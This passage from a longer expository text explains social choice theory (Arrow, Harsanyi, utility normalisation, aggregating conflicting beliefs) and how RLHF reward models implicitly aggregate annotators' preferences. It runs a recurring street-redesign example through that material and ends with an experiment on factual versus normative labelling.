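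Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to ask people for more than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that asks people to give each option a grade, such as "good" or "terrible", and ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, with grades in place of rankings. But it needs people to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds can differ greatly, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. The rule therefore depends on comparisons between people, which Arrow had tried to avoid.

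### Why stronger measurements aren't enough

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that take each person's full utility function. He proved that cardinal utilities, which record the size of the gaps between options, do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless they can be compared between people.

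The reason is that, without comparisons between people, the result must stay the same when one person's scale is stretched or shifted. Take a resident whose utility is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. Stretching and shifting her scale can turn these numbers into 100 and 99, or any other pair in which A is higher, so the size of the gap cannot affect the group's ranking of A against B. Her utility for C could show how large the gap is relative to her other preferences, but independence rules out using it. The group's ranking of A against B can therefore use only the fact that she prefers A, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

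Comparisons between people make it possible to meet all of Arrow's conditions, but different rules need different comparisons. Adding utilities requires comparing people's gains and losses, while helping the worst-off requires comparing their levels of utility. On the street, doubling the minority's numbers changes which option has the larger sum but not which option the worst-off rule selects. If 1 is added to each of the minority's numbers instead, A still has the larger sum, by 100 to 92, but the worst-off rule switches from B to A, because the residents who do badly under B are now the worst off overall.

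If people's gains and losses can be compared and everyone has an equal stake, majority voting between two options produces the highest total utility. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces the highest total. If the 60 residents who prefer A each have a stake of 0.8 and the 40 who prefer B each have a stake of 1, A wins by 48 to 40.

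### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding utilities, starting from choices between gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions. The first two are that each individual's ranking of gambles and the group's ranking obey expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The third is a Pareto condition: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

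It follows that the group's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of x to person i, and the weights aᵢ are positive.

A case with two people shows why other formulas fail. Suppose one outcome gives them utilities of 1 and 0, another gives 0 and 1, and a third gives each of them 0.5. A coin toss between the first two outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome. The Pareto condition then requires the group to be indifferent as well. Now suppose the group's utility is that of its worst-off member. Each result of the toss is worth 0 to the group, so the toss is worth 0, while the third outcome is worth 0.5, which contradicts the group's indifference. With the sum, the toss and all three outcomes are worth 1, so there is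 no contradiction.

The same case is a reason to doubt the conditions. The coin toss always leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject this kind of Pareto condition, since they may prefer the equal outcome even if neither person does.

### The weights

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the street example, if each of the 60 residents has a weight of 1 and each of the 40 has a weight of *a*, the totals are 60 for A and 12 + 40*a* for B. A wins if *a* is below 1.2, and B wins if it is above. The theorem excludes only C, which the Pareto condition already excludes because every resident prefers B to C. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (first published in 1991), therefore calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian".

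Researchers have proposed further axioms to make the weights equal. One is anonymity, which roughly requires that swapping two people's utilities not change the group's ranking. But this makes sense only if their utilities are already on a common scale.

In Harsanyi's other argument, an observer chooses for the street without knowing which resident they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. An observer who maximises expected utility would pick A, because its average utility is 0.6 and B's is 0.52. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing from behind a suitable "veil of ignorance" would instead pick the option that is best for the worst-off position, which is B. In either case, the observer must compare being a resident who loses wide pavements with being one who loses a road for cars, so the problem of comparing utilities between people remains.

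### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Sen and Weymark also object that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and that he gives no reason to think these utilities measure how well people's lives go. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

For example, a utility of 0.2 for B means that a resident is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of A and an 80 per cent chance of C. B might give her half the benefit of A, with her utility for B lower than 0.5 only because she likes taking risks. If this is true of all 60 residents and the minority's numbers are accurate, total well-being is 60 for A and 70 for B, even though the utilities derived from gambles favour A.

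Harsanyi replied that if a society always chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare just disguises the fact that it is utilitarian. Greaves defends him by arguing that, before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" did not fix how large one gain was compared with another. If so, Harsanyi was making a vague word precise, not confusing two quantities. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead strengthen the theorem's assumptions until its conclusion can be read as utilitarian. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that a defence by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds the defence inadequate as a normative argument.

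Harsanyi has a strong reply to the charge of confusion. On a street where every resident is like the 60, all would prefer a 30 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. Adding up their well-being would favour B, by 0.5 to 0.3 per person, and overrule this unanimous preference. So a group that obeys expected utility theory can act on the other measure of well-being only by violating Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Some people would accept this because they think a taste for risk should not decide how much a benefit counts. Their disagreement with Harsanyi is about what should count, so defining "well-being" more precisely would not settle it.

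Harsanyi's theorem also covers just one set of individual preferences at a time, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when preferences change. Mongin (1994) proves a similar result for rules that must handle many possible sets of preferences. That setting is closer to the problem of designing a machine that keeps learning what people want.

### Putting everyone on a common scale

Some proposals try to set the weights by calculation. Range normalisation scales each person's utilities so that their worst option is at 0 and their best is at 1. The utilities in the street example already have this form, so A wins 60 to 52.

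Variance normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same spread by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary around their average. The standard deviation is about 0.43 for each of the 60 residents and 0.41 for each of the 40, so the 60 have slightly less influence than under range normalisation, though A still wins. If the groups had 56 and 44 members, range normalisation would pick A by 56 to 55.2, but variance normalisation would pick B by about 134 to 130.

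The results of both methods also depend on which options are listed. Suppose the council adds option D, which turns the street into a slip road for a motorway. On the original scale, the 60 give it −1 and the 40 give it 0. Range normalisation then gives the 60 utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D, and the totals become 60 for A and 76 for B. Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the winner, and the same happens under variance normalisation.

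It might help to fix the ends of the scale once and for all, for example at the best and worst lives each person can imagine. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that even if this makes people comparable, the way it compares them is unattractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar, who would both score the maximum when they got their favourite diet. It isn't obvious that treating these scores as equal is fair to the person with modest tastes.

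The best argument for normalisation is that it gives everyone a similar amount of influence, much as each voter gets one vote. This is a reasonable way to share power but a poor way to measure gains and losses, because a resident who barely cares about the street would count as much as one whose shop would close. A designer who chooses either method is therefore making a judgement about fairness, even though the method looks like a technical correction.

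### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities in each gamble as given, but residents of a real street would disagree about them. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proves that, under technical assumptions, only dictatorial rules can combine individuals who have their own beliefs and utilities into a group with its own beliefs and utilities while meeting weak Pareto conditions. Under a strong Pareto condition, no rule can do this. An earlier version, Mongin (1993), gives exceptions, including cases in which everyone has the same beliefs or the same utilities.

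The trouble comes from agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Suppose half the residents run shops and want a busier street, while the other half want a quieter one. Each person gets a utility of 1 if they get their wish and −1 if they don't. The shopkeepers think there is a 90 per cent chance that closing the road to cars will bring more visitors, and the others put the chance at 10 per cent. Both groups give closing the road an expected utility of 0.8, so everyone supports it. But no single probability would make both groups expect to gain.

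Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it has no normative force, because the two sides agree on the policy but not on the reasons for it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler draw a similar conclusion in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). They apply the Pareto condition only to choices on which people's beliefs are identical, and show that the group's utilities and probabilities can then both be weighted combinations of those of its members.

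With this repair, the group's belief after new evidence depends on whether it averages the residents' probabilities before or after updating them. Suppose the residents put the probability that the street will be busier at 90 and 10 per cent, then see evidence that everyone agrees is nine times as likely if the street will be busier as if it won't. Averaging first gives 50 per cent, which the evidence raises to 90. Updating first gives about 99 and 50 per cent, which average to about 74.

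A machine could also keep people's beliefs separate, calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs, and choose the plan with the highest weighted sum. No other plan would then look better to everyone at the outset. But the weights change as the machine learns. If they start equal and a trial closure makes the street busier, the machine multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given to that result, which was 0.9 for the shopkeepers and 0.1 for the other residents. From then on the shopkeepers count nine times as much. Both sides could have accepted this plan in advance, since each expected the evidence to favour them. However, people who were wrong about visitor numbers lose influence over decisions about noise, even though their dislike of noise hasn't changed.

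### Which condition to give up

These theorems show which conditions conflict, so they can reveal when a system promises something impossible, but they can't show which condition to abandon. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments", and critics reject different ones. Mongin objects to Pareto conditions when beliefs conflict, Mackie to independence, and others to Harsanyi's requirement that a group should treat risk as a rational individual would. Sen's liberal paradox shows a further conflict between the Pareto condition and individual rights. Lehtinen's *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* suggests that Arrow's theorem may have no far-reaching consequences for democracy, because one of its conditions is not normatively acceptable.

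Some of these disputes are about facts that can't be read from people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking money from Peter, who is rich, and giving it to Paul, who is poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were the rich one, since each wants more money for himself. A rule that uses only the pattern of rankings must therefore treat the two transfers alike. Anyone who thinks the transfers differ must decide to give the machine more information than people's preferences between the options.

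The council could ask the residents which rule they consider fair. Their answers would be a descriptive finding about their meta-values, but the council would still have to make judgements of its own. If 60 favoured majority voting and 40 favoured the Borda count, it would need a rule for combining those answers too. Even if all 100 agreed, the council would have to decide whether to include the 25 children, whose admission changes the result.

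## Mathematical results on systems that infer and combine at once

Fitting one reward function to everyone's data, as RLHF does, combines people's preferences according to a rule, whether or not the developers meant to choose one. Researchers have identified the rule in several common cases.

### Learning from many drivers at once

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) covers IRL from recordings of many people's behaviour. As in ordinary IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and comfort when driving. In the model, each person i has weights wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ, where w\* is a shared set of weights and ηᵢ is random noise with the same distribution for everyone. Each person acts optimally for her own weights. The goal is to find a policy that does well by the shared weights w\*.

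They justify the shared weights with an analogy that Rawls drew from linguistics. People who speak a language share its grammar, but they get tired or distracted and make mistakes. In the same way, people may share a moral grammar that they apply imperfectly. If so, the differences between drivers are errors, and pooling their data can average them out.

When the recordings come from many drivers, IRL algorithms like the one that Ziebart applied to taxi drivers match the average of everyone's feature totals. Noothigattu and colleagues compare the resulting policy with a simple benchmark, which is to pick one driver at random and copy her for the whole trip. By the shared weights, the two policies earn total rewards within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the recordings are long enough and the number of drivers n satisfies

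n ≥ 72 · d · ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

Here d is the number of features. With three features and γ = 0.9, the total reward in their model cannot exceed about 17. The formula shows that data from about 80,000 drivers, each recorded for 38 steps, are enough to get within 1 of the benchmark with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer drivers may be enough in practice, because the formula does not give the minimum.

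Copying a random driver is not the best policy, because her weights contain noise. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the expected loss grows at most in proportion to the number of features, but it doesn't disappear as more drivers join. They also found that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, however much data it has.

The counterexample has three options, which could be a balanced, a fast and a smooth driving style. The balanced style is best by the shared weights, but the noise pushes many drivers towards speed or comfort, and exactly a third of all drivers end up with each style. A different set of shared weights, under which another style is best, also produces exact thirds, so nobody could tell which set is the true one, even from infinitely many recordings.

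Systems that infer and combine preferences at once can do better in some simpler problems, where people choose once from a fixed list and the researcher knows how the noise is distributed. In simulations with 500 agents, an algorithm that searched for the shared weights most likely to produce the observed choices often found the best option even when few agents had picked it. Choosing the most popular option failed in those cases.

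This reasoning depends on people being like-minded. Suppose 60 drivers always take the motorway because they hate delays, and 40 always take the back road because they hate noise. A noisily rational model fitted to the pooled trips describes a driver who slightly prefers the motorway and takes it 60 per cent of the time, which is true of nobody in the group. The formula above still holds, because it makes no assumption about how the drivers differ, but the drivers no longer share weights that would make copying a random driver a good idea.

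Treating the 40 drivers' dislike of noise as an error is also a judgement about whose preferences are correct. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point in their ethics statement, warning that learning from people whose values are not centred on "a reasonable moral system" may lead to undesirable behaviour, and that developers must think about whom to select as teachers. Developers cannot determine from the recordings which moral systems are reasonable.

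### RLHF as a Borda count

RLHF pools comparisons in much the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that an option wins against the others. This definition gives the same ranking as the points system.

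The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of options comes up equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a best fit exists.

The proof uses the fact that, leaving aside the small penalty, each option's predicted win total equals its actual win total at the best fit. If the model predicted fewer wins for an option than people gave it, raising that option's score would improve the fit. In the Bradley-Terry model, an option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win total, so the scores rank the options by their actual win totals.

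The effect occurs on the council's street, where 60 of the 100 residents rank the options A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of B and C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is 0.4. With C's score set at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so B comes first.

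| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every percentage wrong and picks the wrong winner between A and B, but its total for each option is exactly right. More data would not fix these errors. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which red beats blue by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people like blue best.

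B may still be a reasonable choice for the street, since nobody ranks it last. But chatbot developers normally haven't considered whether they want the Borda count, and some of its properties are awkward for them.

The result depends on which pairs people compare. If the council asks about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs, A comes first. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the council adds a design almost identical to C. Everyone prefers B to the new design, but only 60 per cent prefer A to it, so B's lead over A grows from 0.2 to 0.6. Similarly, a developer who samples many similar bad responses could change which good response wins.

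The Borda count can also differ from the sum of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if people gave numerical ratings and the developer fitted scores by least squares, each score would approach the average rating. Like adding up utilities, this method would make A the winner in the street example and would require a common scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how this could hurt people. A company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on university admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and usually prefer information about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the students who need it.

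Income in this example is called hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model does not receive as input. In most RLHF, the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator followed are also hidden context. One public dataset combines answers from people who were told to prefer helpful responses with answers from people told to prefer harmless ones.

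Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range for responses people disagree about. On the public dataset, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with no prior information about it. A developer can then favour responses whose low-end score is good. This made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But deciding how much to penalise disagreement is another choice about aggregation, because a heavy penalty lets a minority block responses that most people want.

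### One label for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice even though it breaks most of the basic axioms of social choice. They argue that the violations disappear under mild assumptions. As Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues assume that a single person labels each comparison, and show that RLHF then picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

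This is compatible with the Borda result. If only one person labels each pair, an option that beats all the others in the records has won every one of its recorded comparisons. It therefore has the highest possible win total, so the Borda count puts it first.

However, the Condorcet winner in the records can differ from the one among the people. Suppose the council asks one randomly chosen resident about each pair of options. In the records, A will beat both B and C only 36 per cent of the time, while B will beat both A and C 40 per cent of the time. The remaining 24 per cent of the time, the records will contain a cycle, even though the residents' majority preferences contain none.

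The two results describe different situations. For example, there might be 1,000 streets whose residents are divided in the same way, with one label for each pair of options on each street. A reward model that scored each street separately would put A first on about 360 streets and B first on about 400, and give all three options equal scores on the rest. A model that learned one set of scores for all the streets would fit the pooled percentages and put B first everywhere.

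Real reward models probably fall somewhere between the two. Developers rarely collect many labels for the same pair of responses, which favours Xiao and colleagues' assumption. But a reward model is meant to score new responses by generalising from similar ones, which brings back the pooled percentages. The model does not reliably choose A in either case, even though a majority of residents prefer A to each alternative.

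### Cycles that no score can represent

A single score for each option cannot represent a cycle. Dong and colleagues consider three responses where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each result requires the preferred response to score higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score where it began.

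It is less clear how often this happens. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner, though the losing options can also form a cycle when there is one. According to Dong and colleagues, the paper also shows that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Adding annotators cannot be enough by itself, because with only three options and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a majority cycle levels off at about 9 per cent however many people vote. That chance approaches certainty as the number of options grows, and a chatbot can choose from an enormous number of responses. However, real people's rankings are less random than this calculation assumes.

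Dong and colleagues add that the number of cycles a reward model encounters depends on how it represents the responses. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from that list. If two of the three responses in a cycle have the same embedding, the model treats them as the same response and the cycle disappears.

They split the model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the embedding becomes more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no score can fit, and it tends to grow as the added detail reveals more cycles. They measured both on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, among other data. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

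Dong and colleagues show that training the embedding and the score together, as developers usually do, isn't guaranteed to find the best balance. In their model of repeated training, the process either keeps changing or settles at a point where every response in the data gets the same score. The balance that minimises the error is also not necessarily the fairest one. A coarse embedding fits better partly because it cannot represent some of the things people disagree about.

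Another approach drops the single score. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, such that no other option or lottery would be expected to beat it in a majority vote. When there is a Condorcet winner, as on the street, the lottery always chooses it. In the earlier cycle, with groups of 35, 33 and 32 residents, it chooses A 36 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 34 per cent.

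Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that Nash learning from human feedback computes this old voting rule. The method trains a model to produce responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any competing model. It solves the problem of cycles but follows the majority more closely than RLHF does. Under this rule, the 40 residents who want wider pavements would never get them, although they do under the Borda count.

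### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give every response whatever score fits best. In practice, a reward model must compute all its scores from the same features, including scores for responses nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, analyse how such differences between RLHF and voting affect the standard theorems.

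Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version now known as linear social choice. Each response is a list of feature values. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of those values, and the fitted reward must be one too. They test the fitted reward against Pareto optimality, which is the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem, and pairwise majority consistency. The second axiom requires the fitted reward to follow the majority's preferences between pairs of responses whenever those preferences form a ranking without cycles.

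The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition but fails majority consistency, as the street example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry model can violate both conditions.

In the counterexample to Pareto optimality, two-thirds of the annotators value detail and warmth equally, and the other third want as little detail as possible. The feature names are illustrative.

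| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the responses 1, 2, 3 and the smaller group ranks them 3, 2, 1. Preferences on every pair therefore split two to one, and the best fit puts equal gaps between the three scores. Detail also falls in equal steps from response 1 to response 3, so the fitted reward gives all its weight to detail and none to warmth.

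Now suppose each response also has a near-copy, too similar to change the fit much. The copy of response 3 has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. The larger group prefers the copy because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail. The smaller group also prefers it because it has less detail. But the fitted reward ranks the copy below the original, reversing a preference that everyone shares.

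Hollender and Kraiczy point out that two or three principles could replace the annotators. Some developers have people or models compare responses according to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each principle is a voter, the same failure means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. Unanimity, which is rare among thousands of annotators, should be common among a few principles.

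They also show that a more flexible reward function doesn't solve the problem if it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and they prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their weights. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss (the measure of error that training minimises) with another of the same general shape doesn't help either. They conjecture, but don't prove, that larger networks of any fixed design can fail too. Their examples are carefully constructed, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

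Changing the data works better. The difference between two responses can be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows which features change and whose length shows by how much. In the table, long arrows along the "detail" direction dominate the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, a linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference. Developers can easily rescale the arrows to equal length, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the features they started with.

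Ge and colleagues instead replace the fitting procedure with a rule adapted from voting theory, which meets both axioms. It is unclear whether developers should want the second axiom, majority consistency. If 51 per cent of annotators value only detail and 49 per cent value only warmth, it requires the reward to reflect only the first group's preferences, and to reflect only the second group's if two per cent of annotators change sides. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that many applications would do better with a compromise.

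### How much welfare a pooled rule can lose

An axiom shows whether a rule can go wrong, but not how much harm results. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure that harm using distortion, adapting an idea that Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced for voting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes distortion as a measure of how far an alignment method can fall short of the best possible total utility. It is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the total the method achieves.

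Suppose that 19 people have a utility of 1 for option A and 0 for option B, while 81 people have 0 for A and 0.05 for B. Everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. The 19 choose A almost every time, while the 81 choose B only about 62 per cent of the time because their preference is weak. B still wins the pooled vote, by 50.4 to 49.6 per cent, although A's total utility of 19 is about 4.7 times B's total of 4.05.

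With two options, utilities between 0 and 1 and a fairly large β, this factor cannot be much larger than β/2, which is 5 here. A person with a strong preference moves the vote by almost half a vote from an even split, while a person with a weak preference of size g moves it by at most βg/4. The weak preferences can therefore outweigh the strong ones only if their total size is large enough, which limits the loss.

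If people answered without noise, β would be infinite and there would be no limit, since someone who barely cares would count as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake. The noise is useful because it carries information about how strongly people feel, but only if people who care more also answer more consistently.

*Algorithmic Impact* reaches a related conclusion about RLHF. It assumes that utilities are linear, that the system gets the same questions in use as in training, and that the system chooses between responses at random, with the probabilities given by the fitted model. Under these conditions, each person's average welfare is the same as if the system had answered each question by picking a random annotator and giving the response that annotator preferred.

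This is consistent with the Borda result, since both follow from the fact that the fitted model reproduces each option's win total. If the council's model received random pairs of options and chose between them with its fitted probabilities, it would choose A, B and C as often overall as randomly selected residents would. If further training pushed it to always give the highest-scoring answer, it would choose B every time. The difference also affects whether annotators have a reason to answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a developer who optimises the reward is using the Borda count. When a system instead imitates random annotators who answer without noise, no annotator can gain by misreporting.

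However, *Algorithmic Impact* proves that picking a random person to decide, though it encourages honesty, has unlimited distortion, for the reason shown by the example of the 19 people. In the paper's tests on real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot responses and trolley problems, the loss was limited because the data did not contain a small group with very strong preferences opposed to a large group with weak ones.

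### Making the rule an explicit setting

Many recent methods let a developer choose the aggregation rule openly. Rawat lists several, including one that maximises the reward of the worst-off group and one based on maximal lotteries, but notes that some exist only as preprints. These methods usually need more information than anonymous comparisons, which can look the same whether annotators firmly disagree or barely care. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that comparing two responses is not enough to deal with such differences, and that developers need people to compare three.

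Some rules have a setting that moves gradually from one ethical principle to another. Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed one in 2022 for combining value systems, which are descriptions of how much weight a person gives to each of several values. For each value, the rule picks the group weight x that minimises

|x − a₁|ᵖ + |x − a₂|ᵖ + … + |x − aₙ|ᵖ

where aᵢ is the weight that person i gives it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, 60 residents give quiet streets a weight of 8, 30 give them 4 and 10 give them 0. With p = 1, the rule minimises the total distance from everyone's view. It picks the median, 8, which is the utilitarian end of the scale. With p = 2 it picks the average, 6. As p grows, the largest disagreement matters more and more, and the answer approaches 4, halfway between the extremes. This is the egalitarian end, where nobody is further from the group's weight than they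 have to be.

The individual weights could come from a questionnaire or from IRL, since the weights IRL infers from a driver's trips are a kind of value system. But an observer using IRL who misjudges how rational a driver is could mistake a habit for an extreme value, and at the egalitarian end a single extreme value can change the result for everyone.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule intended to give groups influence in proportion to their size, with a setting that moves it towards majority rule. The rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency only in the limit as this setting goes to infinity, so a developer who wants to keep any proportionality has to give up that axiom.

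*Algorithmic Impact* adds a minimum level of welfare to the utilitarian rule. The system maximises the sum of utilities, but nobody's utility may fall below what a random choice would give them by more than a fixed limit. Suppose the council has ruled out C and will hold a lottery between A and B. A coin toss gives an average utility of 0.6 to each of the 60 residents in the majority and 0.5 to each of the 40 in the minority. Compared with the coin toss, always choosing A adds 24 to the majority's total utility and takes 20 from the minority's, a net gain of 4.

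If no resident may lose more than 0.2, the council can choose A at most 70 per cent of the time, and the net gain falls to 1.6. If nobody may lose anything, the coin toss is the only option left and there is no gain. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that such a limit always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the limit is equivalent to raising the weight of each of the 40 residents from 1 to 1.2, the weight at which A and B tie under Harsanyi's weighted sum.

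In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses, maximising total utility, RLHF and randomly selecting a decision-maker each left some people worse off than random choice would have. The limit prevented this, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter. Most of this fall came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. The calculation shows this trade-off, but deciding whether the others should accept it requires a judgement about fairness.

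The calculation also depends on how the researchers measured people's utilities. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so someone who answered more consistently got larger utilities and more influence on the total. They also had to choose which features to include in the model. If a person cares about something they left out, the minimum protects only the part of her welfare that the model includes.

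With explicit settings, a developer can check what a rule will do before using it, avoid contradictory promises, and tell the public which trade-off the system makes. Outsiders can object to a published value of p or limit on harm, which is difficult when the trade-off results from how often annotators happened to see each pair. But someone still has to choose the setting, the features and the people. *Algorithmic Impact* calls this a question of governance and leaves it open. It adds that ordinary RLHF already gives developers this power, because they decide how much weight each group gets when they recruit annotators.

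## Controlled experiments on how the measurement changes the values found

Developers who recruit annotators also decide what to ask them and when, and both choices can change the values they find. To measure this effect, a researcher has to keep the people or the cases the same and change only the way of asking. Otherwise, different results might only mean that different people want different things.

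### Describing a dog and judging it

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a shortcut for training machines to enforce rules. Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. A developer could pay people to mark which photographs show dogs with these features, then have a program treat every marked dog as a violation. In the experiment, this gave different results from asking people whether each dog broke the rule, although logically the results should be the same.

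The researchers wrote four rules: this pet code, a dress code, a school meal policy and a set of guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features. For each rule they gathered 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and a single yes counted as a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item. In total, 3,373 people took part, including those in a later check.

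The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The gap was often wider for contentious items, meaning those on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. Under the meal rule, the two ways of asking gave significantly different results for 38 per cent of all items and 63 per cent of contentious ones.

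Mistakes adding up across features might explain some of this. If each of three features gets a mistaken yes from one person in ten, and the mistakes are independent, 27 per cent of people will say yes to at least one and so report a violation. But this can't explain all of it, because the people who hadn't seen the rule also gave more yes answers on 11 of the 12 individual features.

The factual group also knew less about the purpose of the task. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore gave a third group the factual questions with some context, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about compliance or violation, or whether they asked about the features before or after the verdict.

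They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because a wrong verdict could harm someone in a way that a wrong description would not. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a dog counts as large. When she describes the dog, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should call it large because the probability is above 50 per cent. When she judges whether the dog breaks the rule, if she thinks that wrongly banning a dog is three times as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should find a violation only above 75 per cent, so she lets it in. The experiment didn't measure how bad participants thought each mistake was, so this remains a hypothesis.

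The gap also appeared when the researchers trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against direct human verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on direct verdicts and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. On the forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by about 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1 per cent, although results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs.

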